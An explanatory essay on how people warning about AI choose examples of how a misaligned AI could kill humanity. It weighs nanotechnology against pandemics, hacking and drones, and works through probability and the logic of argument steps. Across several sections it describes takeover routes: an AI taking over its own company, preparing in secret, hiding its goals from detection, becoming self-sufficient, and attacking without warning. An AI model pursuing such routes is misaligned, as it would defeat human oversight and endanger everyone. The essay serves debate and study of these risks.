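# Choosing examples when warning about AI: sincere belief and audience credibility

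## What the dispute is about

Listeners who are warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone reasonably want to know how a program running in a data centre would do it. Some advocates answer with the method they themselves take most seriously. For about two decades that has often been molecular nanotechnology, meaning hypothetical machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. Other advocates choose a danger the listener already finds credible, such as a pandemic, a cyberattack or hacked robots. Nanotechnology can make the whole warning sound like science fiction. A familiar danger is easier to believe, but the speaker may not think it the likely one, and it may not support the same conclusion.

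Advocates have argued over this choice since at least 2013, mostly on internet forums, and they often misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different things. A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It need not be hostile; in the usual picture, it harms people because they are in its way or because it has another use for the matter they are made of. A *superintelligence* is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The *kill mechanism* is the physical means by which a misaligned AI is supposed to kill or disable humanity. It is one part of a speaker's *threat model*, which is the full account of the causes, steps and means of disaster, and how likely each is. Much of the dispute is between people who share nearly all of a threat model and differ only about the kill mechanism.

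### Where the nanotechnology example came from

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. He imagined a factory, with belts, gears and arms, small enough to assemble materials molecule by molecule. Such a factory could build copies of itself, and the copies could do the same, so one would soon become a vast number. Drexler's admirers expected human engineers to build these factories soon. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and became the best-known proponent of the view that misaligned AI will probably kill everyone. In 1999 he guessed that the technology would arrive no later than 2010.

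In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology examples of the danger from AI, human engineers no longer develop the technology; the AI does. In a version from the 2000s, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to start building more advanced machinery. He estimated that this would take about a week, but stressed that it was only the method he could think of and that a mind running a million times faster would presumably think of a better one. A version from around 2013 has more stages, with each generation of tiny machines making the next until the AI has "diamondoid" nanotechnology, made of stiff, diamond-like material. Yudkowsky used that version to explain why a superintelligence would not bother to earn money when it could rearrange matter directly, not to describe how it might kill people.

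The best-known version comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be fatal. It begins with the emailed order and an unwitting human helper, as before, and ends with "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying microscopic machines that spread through the air, get into people's bodies and kill everybody at the same moment. The passage supports a more general claim, that a sufficiently capable mind with almost any channel to the outside world could soon gain overwhelming power without depending on human industry. Yudkowsky says he usually gives nanotechnology as his concrete example because other people have already analysed in some detail what it could physically do.

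He calls the scenario his "lower-bound model", and the label matters because a *lower-bound example* is meant to show the least a superintelligence could do, not to predict what it would do. Let T be the event that a misaligned AI kills everyone and N the event that it uses nanotechnology. A speaker who predicts death by nanotechnology asserts both T and N, and P(T and N) can never exceed P(T), so the extra detail can only make the prediction less likely to come true. Someone who offers a lower bound makes a weaker claim, that nanotechnology *or something at least as effective* is within reach. That is at least as likely as nanotechnology alone being within reach, and every further route that might work can only raise the probability.

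This answers the charge that nanotechnology is a needless detail, but only for a listener who already accepts that nanotechnology could work. Someone who thinks it impossible has no reason to treat it as a minimum. Listeners do change their minds about such things. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that largely solved the problem. AlphaFold 2 removed one objection to one early step, but most of the scientific doubt concerns the later steps, in which machines made from proteins build machines made from something like diamond.

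### What happens when a reader looks it up

In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale searched for research on "diamondoid bacteria" and found nothing on Google Scholar. An ordinary web search found a handful of pages, all by Yudkowsky or traceable to him, the oldest of which was a tweet from September 2021. The physicist thought coining the term was unwise, whatever the merits of the idea, because it sounds so much like an established term that readers will assume specialists use it, then decide the speaker is making things up when they search and find nothing. Nobody had tested whether readers would draw that last conclusion, but the guess had some support. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of people who worry about AI extinction, had already cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss the whole subject and called it "patently ridiculous".

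There is real research on a related problem, diamond mechanosynthesis, which is the attempt to build with carbon by using a very fine mechanical tip to place atoms on a diamond surface. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, took this up in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as the physicist could tell, everything on the group's list of publications was theory or computer simulation. Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told the physicist that his team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of the surface, then switched to silicon and had more success. The collaboration seems to have petered out in the early 2010s without depositing carbon on diamond in a laboratory.

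The physicist guessed that at the 2023 pace of research such nanofactories were at least sixty years off, if they were possible at all. Commenters immediately replied that the scenario has superintelligences doing the work, perhaps a million of them, rather than human laboratories at the 2023 pace. The physicist answered that experiments, deliveries and sample preparation take just as long however clever the designer is. Neither side could settle that question. The physicist also said explicitly that the investigation debunked only one proposed method, not AI risk. The stalled research therefore mostly makes the phrase less useful with anyone who checks it. It gives much less reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would be dangerous.

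### The quarrel over wording

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that only the name was new. Others had already proposed diamond mechanosynthesis and its use to build microscopic robots, and had observed that bacteria prove self-copying machines of that size can exist. Yudkowsky had never claimed these ideas as his own. One forum participant granted most of this but maintained that the airborne, self-copying part was Yudkowsky's, then withdrew the point when another reader produced an older paper discussing such machines, which Yudkowsky had cited before. The defenders were right about the history, but the complaint was about what a stranger finds when searching for the two-word name. A correct account of where the ideas came from is of little use to a stranger who stops looking before finding it.

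In his response to the investigation, Yudkowsky said he already mostly tried to say "covalently bonded" bacteria instead of "diamondoid", because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond lattices mechanically. He changed the wording for his audience, but the machines he had in mind were much the same as before.

The physicist thought the new wording was worse. A covalent bond is a strong bond that forms when atoms share electrons, and it is the most common bond in organic chemistry. "Covalently bonded bacteria" therefore describes all bacteria, and a reader who looks it up will learn nothing about nanotechnology. A few weeks later the physicist followed up with a longer complaint about a claim Yudkowsky had been making for more than fifteen years. Yudkowsky said that weak forces, which he likened to static cling, hold proteins together where an engineer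 would use covalent bonds. But a protein's chain is covalently bonded from end to end. Weaker forces play a large part in keeping the chain folded, though in some proteins covalent links help too.

Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, and that a general audience first needs to hear that flesh is weaker than diamond for ordinary physical reasons. A protein engineer in the same discussion partly agreed with him, calling "static cling" false as a statement of fact but pretty good as an analogy. An organic chemist mostly sided with the physicist. Yudkowsky gave up saying that biology "sticks to" the weaker bonds, because wood is a counterexample. The physicist showed that an accurate version fits into two sentences: proteins are long chains held in shape by a mixture of forces, some of them weak, whereas the hypothetical machines would be dense crystals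 with no weak links. This seems to me the most telling part of the exchange, because it shows that simplifying for the public didn't require the error.

The chemistry mistake matters because of who notices it. The physicist called such phrases gullibility filters because they drive away people who know the science or check it, leaving those who took the phrase on trust. Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky could just say "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". The physicist vastly preferred this because it would report what Yudkowsky believes without borrowing scientific terms that do not fit. Both thought it very likely that some impressive self-copying machine is possible in principle, but they still disagreed about whether a million superintelligences would ever exist to invent one, and whether they could do it within a year or a few years using only what is available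 on Earth.

### Four ways to answer the question

An advocate can name the mechanism they believe in. Yudkowsky is the obvious example, and he described a full scenario again in a 2025 book with Nate Soares. When people on the forum LessWrong asked in 2013 why nanotechnology kept coming up, one person replied that those who brought it up thought it was possible and that an AI would probably use it. Another participant distinguished persuading outsiders from working out what is true, and was uneasy about letting the needs of persuasion determine what people say when they are trying to find the truth.

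Yudkowsky is less certain about nanomachines than his reputation suggests. In Horgan's interview for *Scientific American*, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky describes nanomachines killing children in their sleep, then interrupts himself with a "Vivid detail warning!" and says he does not know whether nanomachines will be involved. He also sometimes picks an example with the audience in mind. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that someone would have to use a powerful AI for one drastic act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one, and his stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says that he does not advocate this and that it is a stand-in, which he chose because he thinks every real candidate is too far outside acceptable politics to discuss, and because it conveys roughly how much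 power the act would take.

The argument for using examples the audience will find believable goes back to *For FAI* (2013), by leplen, a contributor with a background in materials science. "FAI" is short for friendly AI, an older name for AI that is safe by design. Talk of nanotechnology set off leplen's "crackpot alarm". To leplen, building things atom by atom looked about as feasible as assembling a Lego model by shaking the box blindfolded, and the prospect of showing such writing to colleagues was worrying. The nanotechnology example also seemed unnecessary, because a smarter-than-human AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections, making allies and killing its enemies, as human leaders have done. A blogger later made this a general rule that premises have to be more plausible than the conclusion, so one should start from an AI's speed, memory and skill at planning,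 which most people will grant.

But leplen was fully convinced that ordinary means would be enough and doubted that nanotechnology was practical, so the sincere example was also the credible one. leplen was therefore not recommending a *tailored example*, meaning one chosen because the audience will find it credible rather than because the speaker finds it most likely. The difficulty arises for someone who thinks nanotechnology is the likelier route but talks about elections anyway, and leplen's post contains no argument about whether that is honest.

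A common compromise is to name several mechanisms. One reply to leplen read Yudkowsky as having meant this all along: the AI invents a powerful technology or uses an existing one in a new way, there are a dozen such options, and at least one is likely to work. This reasoning holds as long as the options do not all fail for the same reason. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger went much further, cataloguing the scenarios they could find and sorting them by how capable the AI is, since different catastrophes dominate at different levels. Their aim was to classify risks, not to advise anyone on how to talk to a sceptic. A long list can also give a listener more claims to doubt.

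Finally, an advocate can decline to name any mechanism. One forum writer argued against analysing particular techniques, because for each one that people discuss there may be countless others that nobody has thought of. If Drexler had died before he came up with nanotechnology, people might have looked only at cyberwar, decided that humans could cope with it, and concluded from that alone that AI was no great threat. In his remarks to Horgan, Yudkowsky warns that added details make a story sound more plausible while making it less probable, which favours saying less. But he also says that people can go astray by happily picturing a mosquito net over a child's bed while refusing ever to picture the failure of AI alignment in concrete terms. A listener who asks "how?" and hears only that something smarter would find a way also has very little to check.

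### Changing the mechanism and changing the danger

All four answers concern the means. A speaker makes a *change of mechanism* by keeping the claim that misaligned AI may kill everyone but naming a different means, such as elections and manipulation instead of nanotechnology. A *change of danger* is a bigger step, in which the speaker talks about a different problem from the one that worries them most. The two are easy to confuse because the same word can be used for both. "AI could cause a pandemic" may mean that a misaligned AI releases a disease to get rid of people, or that terrorists use an obedient AI to help them make one. The disease could be identical, but in the terrorists' case the AI does what its user wants, so making AI more obedient would not help.

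Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental problem with artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it will confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes control. He says many people find a rogue AI implausible and have wrongly dismissed the risk of extinction for that reason. Nielsen believes this is the core of the problem, so he is not tailoring his argument to his audience. An advocate whose real fear is misaligned AI, and who borrows his argument because it is better received, would be substituting a different danger for the one they fear.

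People often criticise one of these moves with an objection that applies mainly to the other. One objection is that a listener who worries about terrorists will ask for tighter limits on who may use AI, but will leave companies free to build systems that nobody can control. This is a serious objection to changing the danger, but it has little force against an advocate who says that a misaligned AI might use a disease, because that advocate's listeners are still worrying about the AI. People misapply defences too. "The exact means doesn't matter, since a superintelligence would find one" is a decent defence of swapping nanotechnology for a pandemic, which advocates argued over in December 2023. It does not defend swapping a misaligned AI for a terrorist, who is not a superintelligence and might well fail to find a means.

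## Working out what you believe about the mechanism

Many people who have thought hard about how AI might cause a catastrophe spread their probability over several mechanisms, although the advice to "just name the mechanism you think most likely" assumes that a speaker has one in mind. For example, a hypothetical speaker might be sure that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but put 15 per cent on nanotechnology as the means, 12 per cent on an engineered disease, 8 per cent on robots and drones, 5 per cent on a war that the AI provokes between humans, and 60 per cent on something nobody has thought of yet. Nanotechnology is the most likely mechanism she can name, but she thinks it is 85 per cent likely to be the wrong answer. Talking about disease instead would be at most a small compromise, because she thinks it only three percentage points less likely.

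The 60 per cent is a reasonable thing to believe, even if it may look like a dodge. A scientist in 1850 could have guessed few of the inventions of the following century. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and then technologies "we haven't yet concretely anticipated". Nobody can give an example of a thing they haven't thought of, so every concrete example she offers has to come from the other 40 per cent. Even her most sincere answer will therefore misrepresent what she believes unless she says how much she has left out.

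### What an example can be chosen for

A speaker may pick an example because it is likely, because it is a lower bound, because it is the easiest to explain, or because it is the best studied. The same person can pick examples for different reasons in different places without changing their mind.

The second part of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of an AI called Sable that wipes out humanity. In an online note, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that they chose the scenario "because it's plausible and easy to write". They set it close to the present for the same reason, and say they are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon. Yudkowsky is the best-known believer in the nanotechnology example, but he and Soares deliberately gave Sable no general ability to build things atom by atom, because they think an AI could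 win without it.

Nanotechnology is used as an example mainly because it is the best studied. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), the standard technical book on the subject, contains designs for computers made of sliding diamond rods. Drexler chose rods because they were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics on that scale, and nobody needs to believe that a superintelligence would compute with them. Four years later he and Ralph Merkle analysed a design closer to the physical limits and calculated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though their assumptions were less cautious. In 1998 Robert Freitas analysed a design for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that this exact design wouldn't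 work, but they value it because somebody did the calculations. But people choose what to study for many reasons, so how much they have written about a technology is poor evidence of whether an AI would use it.

### Is nanotechnology Yudkowsky's forecast?

Yudkowsky mostly doesn't present the nanotechnology scenario as a forecast, though he comes closer to forecasting it than the label "lower bound" suggests. In *AGI Ruin* he concludes that losing a conflict with a powerful AI "looks at least as deadly as" everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second, and "at least" marks a minimum. Readers can still easily miss the label. At the start of the 2023 investigation *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the physicist reports that some people, when asked what an AI would do, answer that it "will invent molecular nanotechnology" and then kill us all. He calls this the "lower bound" scenario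 almost immediately. Yudkowsky is partly responsible for the confusion, because his own sentence describes how an AI "would" kill everyone and then gives the steps in order, which reads as a prediction to anyone who skips the word "lower-bound".

He is vaguer when he answers aloud. At a conference in 2023, a host asked him to sketch one or two possibilities, and he named several: an extremely persuasive AI, a virus that makes people easier to persuade, synthetic biology, and machines built with stronger bonds than living things. He compared the difficulty to sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, where people could follow the plans and still be surprised by the cold air. He did say that he doesn't expect marching robot armies with glowing red eyes.

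He states his beliefs most clearly in another note to the book, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, where he and Soares make several claims with different degrees of confidence. They think machines of this kind are physically possible, and their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out how to build them. They see "no guarantee" that it would start with these machines, because it might find something faster. Their forecast is about a class of technologies. They write that the most likely outcome is that the AI invents something "at least as powerful as nanotech" and humanity loses. They also say that none of this is critical to the book's argument, since humanity would lose even in a world without such technology.

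Disproving nanotechnology would therefore weaken the claim that some equally powerful technology is possible, because that claim would lose its most fully worked-out example. It would not affect the claim that an AI could win without any such technology, but that claim needs its own argument, which calculations about diamond gears can't provide.

The argument for the lower bound starts with algae, which are solar-powered factories about a micron across that copy themselves and can double in number in less than a day. Factories like that must therefore be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares add that natural selection is limited because it works by small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful on their own, so it rarely finds a design that is useless until it is finished. Giraffes still have a nerve that runs from the brain down the neck and back up to the throat, about fifteen feet in all,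 because no series of small improvements leads to the direct route. A designer who can plan ahead should be able to do better than natural selection.

Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite precedent is Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the books ever written would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses about fifty. They offer this as a success for reasoning from biology to technology, and I think they are right. But such reasoning only sets a lower bound on what physics allows, which doesn't tell us what anybody can build by a given date. By their own figures, more than sixty years later, the storage element in a modern memory card is nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds a fifty-seventh as much.

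Yudkowsky and Soares get from one to the other with a further guess in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, that designing such machines is mostly a matter of thinking and that the testing wouldn't take long. The physicist and the commenters were arguing about this guess when they disagreed over whether a million superintelligences could speed up an experiment. Someone who calls nanotechnology their lower bound should say which bound they mean, because the biology supports the first much better than the second.

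### One silent option is enough

One forum writer defended the nanotechnology example on grounds of game theory, and I think it makes most sense read that way. Suppose a government plans to wait until an AI misbehaves and then destroy it. Waiting is safe only if every method of attack open to the AI would give people enough warning to respond. A capable AI trying to win will look for a method that gives less warning than that, so a single silent, sudden option defeats the plan. The argument works as long as nanotechnology is available to the AI, even if the AI would use something else.

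This makes the argument stronger but narrower. It counters the view that we can wait and see, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would want to attack, and it doesn't count against plans to stop such an AI from being built. It also depends on the preparations going unnoticed as well as the attack. A method that kills everyone in a second still gives plenty of warning if it takes two years of conspicuous construction.

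The same writer thought nanotechnology was a bad way to introduce the subject to newcomers, because a secret plot to kill everyone makes them picture an evil human scientist. The writer preferred to compare the AI to a wildfire that exploits every opportunity at once, including security holes, bribable officials and mispriced markets. The writer admitted that this was less probable than the nanotechnology story, since it requires more things to happen, but thought it more representative of how an AI behaves. That is a respectable reason for choosing an example, and it doesn't depend on whether the listener finds the details believable.

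### Advocates who believe in ordinary means

A speaker who talks about hacking or drones may be saying what they think. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could be dangerous without being much cleverer than people, mainly because there could be so many of them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together against humanity, they could earn money, recruit human allies and set up a base that people couldn't easily reach. Karnofsky presented this as an alternative to the usual story of a superintelligence with extraordinary inventions, and he thought it worrying enough by itself.

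Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, disagreed with Yudkowsky about timing. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, also from 2022, he argued that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. This objection holds even if nanotechnology is feasible. His earlier essay, *What Failure Looks Like*, describes humanity losing control without mentioning nanotechnology or disease. When Christiano picks a dull mechanism, he is forecasting which capabilities will come first.

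A 2023 forum essay, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, has the most detailed scenario of this type. Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges while showing technicians false readings, and Skynet is the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In the essay, an AI quietly takes control of the company that runs it, installs copies of itself at rival companies, and gives them all a steady supply of advances until people have automated their economies and armies. The author thinks automation is the hard part, because an AI that killed everyone too early would have no workers to run the economy. After that, the author thinks the choice of weapon hardly matters, and suggests half a dozen, including household robots with kitchen knives. The author models the scenario on what humans have done to chimpanzees. Humans have killed about 80 per cent of them in a century, mostly through lost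 habitat, poaching and disease, even though killing them is illegal.

The author calls answers involving nanotechnology "probably wrong" because ordinary weapons would be enough. But that only shows that nanotechnology is unnecessary, and an AI that could build it might still prefer it. One commenter warned against confusing forecasting with *exploratory engineering*, which means working out in detail what would be possible under assumptions that hardly anybody expects to hold exactly. Someone replied that the essay was a great example of exploratory engineering. So a scenario that uses only familiar technology may be no more of a prediction than one that includes diamondoid bacteria.

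### What advocates were saying in 2025 and 2026

In their public statements around the launch of the book, Soares and Yudkowsky mostly described an outcome without specifying the weapon. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares listed "how would they kill us?" among five questions that people tend to start with. He said that the AI keeps building infrastructure for its own purposes and "we die as a side effect", like ants under a skyscraper. In the book's online notes, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* likewise describes the most likely outcome as the AI consuming the Earth for resources.

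These statements about how people would die are sincere, but they are too general to require a choice between nanotechnology and disease. The speaker faces that choice once a listener asks why nobody would stop the building work. People would presumably object to having their farmland covered in solar panels, so the AI must already be strong enough to ignore or remove them, and the speaker should have some explanation of how it became that strong.

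*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, does describe how the killing happens. In its darker ending, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases and uses drones to find the survivors, because people have got in the way of its factories. But this takes up very little of the text. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that such scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and then kill off humanity in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer who has always assumed that superintelligence is possible, thinks the advocates have put their effort into the easier half of the argument.

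Some people leave out the mechanism on purpose. One forum commenter claimed to have a few specific, plausible scenarios but kept them private for fear that sharing them would make someone more likely to carry them out. The commenter also thought the lack of detailed scenarios made the whole case less persuasive. Listeners can't tell whether a speaker is withholding a scenario or doesn't have one, so a speaker who is holding back for safety is better off saying so.

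### Several routes and what they have in common

The reply to *For FAI* about a dozen options rests on simple arithmetic, which can go wrong in an equally simple way. Take four invented routes by which a misaligned superintelligence might be able to kill everyone: nanotechnology, with a chance of 0.3 that it would work; disease, with 0.2; hacked robots, with 0.2; and provoking a war, with 0.1. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail:

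1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.60

Now suppose a chemist proves that the nanotechnology route is impossible. The first factor disappears:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.42

The chemist has refuted nanotechnology, the best route on the list, but the total has fallen by less than a third, so a speaker who believes these numbers can calmly give up that example.

But the routes may not be independent. Suppose that all four require the AI to prepare for months without anyone noticing, and that the chance it could manage this is 0.5. For each route to keep the same overall chance as before, its chance *given* secrecy has to double, to 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the routes are otherwise independent, the total becomes:

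0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.44

The total has dropped from 0.60 to 0.44, even though no single route has become less likely, because the routes now tend to fail together. It also now matters why a route is refuted. If the chemist rules out nanotechnology on chemical grounds alone, the other three routes still give about 0.36. If a security expert shows that no AI could prepare any such attack in secret, the total falls to zero. A listener who learns that the nanotechnology route would fail, but not why, should also become more doubtful about secrecy, which lowers the chance that one of the other routes works to about 0.20.

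Real scenarios often share premises like this. The many seemingly separate endings in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* all come after the AI has gained control of laboratories, factories and robots. A commenter noticed this and, contrary to the author, concluded that the story never reaches its last step if people keep control of the dangerous equipment. Kaveh also challenges what the mechanisms have in common, arguing that hauling the materials for a machine civilisation around the world takes a long time and that nobody could organise a worldwide attack undetected. Replying that the AI would use a different weapon answers neither objection.

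The nanotechnology and drone scenarios also share more basic premises. A December 2025 review of the book in Lawfare identified three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares had left open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If a misaligned AI would not succeed, both scenarios fail.

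Dependence between the routes can also help the speaker, because evidence that AI is getting much more capable makes all of them more likely. Yudkowsky argues this way. He says he can't predict which moves a top chess program would use to beat him, but he can predict that it would win. In effect, he relies almost entirely on the premise that the AI is vastly smarter and treats the individual routes as details. Kaveh replies that the physical world differs from chess because materials and unpredictable events slow down even the cleverest player. I doubt a better choice of kill mechanism could settle that disagreement, so a speaker who shares Yudkowsky's view would do better to defend the premise directly.

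Most speakers who give a route a probability of 0.3 are reporting a hunch. The research group Epoch AI points out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies, such as nanotechnology or extreme bioweapons, would be to develop.

This applies especially to means that nobody has thought of. Adding them to the original four as a fifth independent route, "something else", with a chance of 0.3 raises the total from 0.60 to 0.72. Removing nanotechnology then returns it to 0.60. A speaker can offset any refutation this way by making "something else" a little more likely each time, so it is worth setting its probability before the argument starts.

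### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

A full scenario is a chain of choices, and each one makes the whole story less likely to be right. If a story involves ten choices and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of being right (0.8 to the tenth power). In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that every decision in their own book's story may seem plausible in isolation while the overall path becomes very unlikely, and they say that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They believe the ending is easier to predict than the path because so many paths lead to it.

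People's intuitions about likelihood don't follow the rules of probability. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic work on the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one experiment, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.47 per cent for the combination and 0.14 per cent for the suspension.

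The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. A kill mechanism can do the same for extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people find the danger "a lot more real" when they picture one particular path to it. They call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since they expect the true future to be full of odd details that would look absurd in fiction. It's less clear that this would work on a listener who thinks nanotechnology is nonsense. The analysts could easily believe that Poland would be invaded, but a detail that the listener rejects doesn't support the story in the same way.

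Speakers can make the same mistake. Someone who has described one mechanism for ten years can picture it far more clearly than the alternatives, and may think it more likely for that reason alone. An easy precaution is to write down a probability for "a misaligned AI kills everyone" before writing one for any particular way it might happen, and then check that the second number is no bigger than the first.

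## Checking whether a familiar example proves the same thing

A speaker who switches to disease as her example of how AI could kill everyone may weaken her argument, even when she can discuss it with nearly as much sincerity. The method of killing often supports more than one step of the argument. If disease supports fewer steps than the original method did, neither she nor her listener may notice the gap, because everyone still dies in the new example.

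She can check by writing the argument as numbered steps, changing the mechanism wherever it appears, and asking at each line whether it still follows from the lines above. The argument behind the nanotechnology example goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence.
2. It has long-term goals, and people are in the way or might interfere.
3. It gets machinery that can supply it with power and computer chips without human help.
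4. It kills everyone, too suddenly for anyone to respond.
5. It carries on afterwards and uses the Earth for its own purposes.

Advocates conclude from this that a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that nobody can safely wait for an AI to misbehave before acting. A substitute example can support the first conclusion without supporting the second.

The first two steps don't depend on a weapon, which is why advocates often call the weapon a detail. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. None of these mentions a weapon either. But a listener who doubts that an AI *could* destroy humanity will want an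 example, and some of the supposedly doomed plans rely on spotting an attack in time, so whether they are doomed depends a good deal on the weapon.

### A pandemic in place of nanotechnology

Advocates argued about this substitution in December 2023, in the comments on *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, the physicist's follow-up post about protein chemistry. One commenter thought the talk of strong and weak bonds was putting people off. The commenter wrote that an example of ten engineered pandemics a month would probably make the point and would hardly go beyond existing biology.

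Yudkowsky replied that pandemics "aren't a locally valid substitute step" in his larger argument. A step is locally valid if it follows from the steps before it, whether or not the conclusion is true. He objected that an AI needs its own manufacturing base before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. He thinks a superintelligence could get one by taking over algae and making them build enough computing hardware to run it after the humans die.

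In the numbered version, a tiny machine that runs on sunlight and copies itself can be both the factory in step 3 and the weapon in step 4. A disease is only a weapon, so replacing nanotechnology with a disease leaves step 3 unsupported. Step 4 then stops making sense too, because an AI with long-term goals would ruin them by killing the people who run its power stations.

The commenter answered that the tweet had been explicitly about killing people. This was a fair reply, because Yudkowsky's short versions tend to emphasize the deaths over the factory, and a listener who has heard only those will naturally assume that any sufficiently deadly weapon would work as an example.

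AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* raises much the same objection to Yudkowsky's example. ("TAI" means transformative AI, which is powerful enough to change the world drastically.) The essay points out that if everybody did fall over dead in the same second, the AI would probably die too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The essay estimates that the specialised chips AI runs on last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies at each stage and much of the knowledge in engineers' heads.

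An AI might work out how to do all this, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would have a better chance of noticing. The essay argues that it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors than whether it is lying about its goals. One reader complained that the essay exaggerates the difficulties because it includes no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's side. The complaint is reasonable, but step 3 is still needed. Yudkowsky accepts this and tries to meet that need with his algae example.

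### Killing most people, killing everyone, and surviving afterwards

A pandemic could kill most people but leave some survivors. Even if it killed everyone, there might be no working AI left afterwards. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team had looked for any way an AI could cause complete extinction. They considered only whether an AI could do it, not whether it would want to.

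Nuclear war would most likely not wipe out humanity, even if the AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Disease was more worrying. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill close to 100 per cent, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them.

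Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. It would need the last because it would have to finish killing people after society starts to collapse. This gives step 3 a second purpose. Even a listener who doesn't care what happens to the AI should ask how it would keep running, since an AI that loses power halfway through will probably leave survivors. Yudkowsky's version avoids this particular problem because everyone dies at once.

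A pandemic alone is decent evidence that an AI could kill a huge number of people. It is weaker evidence that an AI could kill everyone, and no evidence that the AI would still be running a year later. It also doesn't explain the AI's motive. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* says that an AI with no long-term goals might destroy itself along with us, as some human murderers do, but that it would also have less reason to seize power. A speaker who wants to keep the pandemic and drop step 3 therefore needs another explanation for why the AI attacks.

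The pandemic example lacks what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines this as AI with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without human labour, mental or physical. If all humans died of a plague one day, it could maintain itself, repair what broke and keep its power plants going. A speaker who uses the pandemic example can ask whether the AI in the story meets that definition on the day the disease appears.

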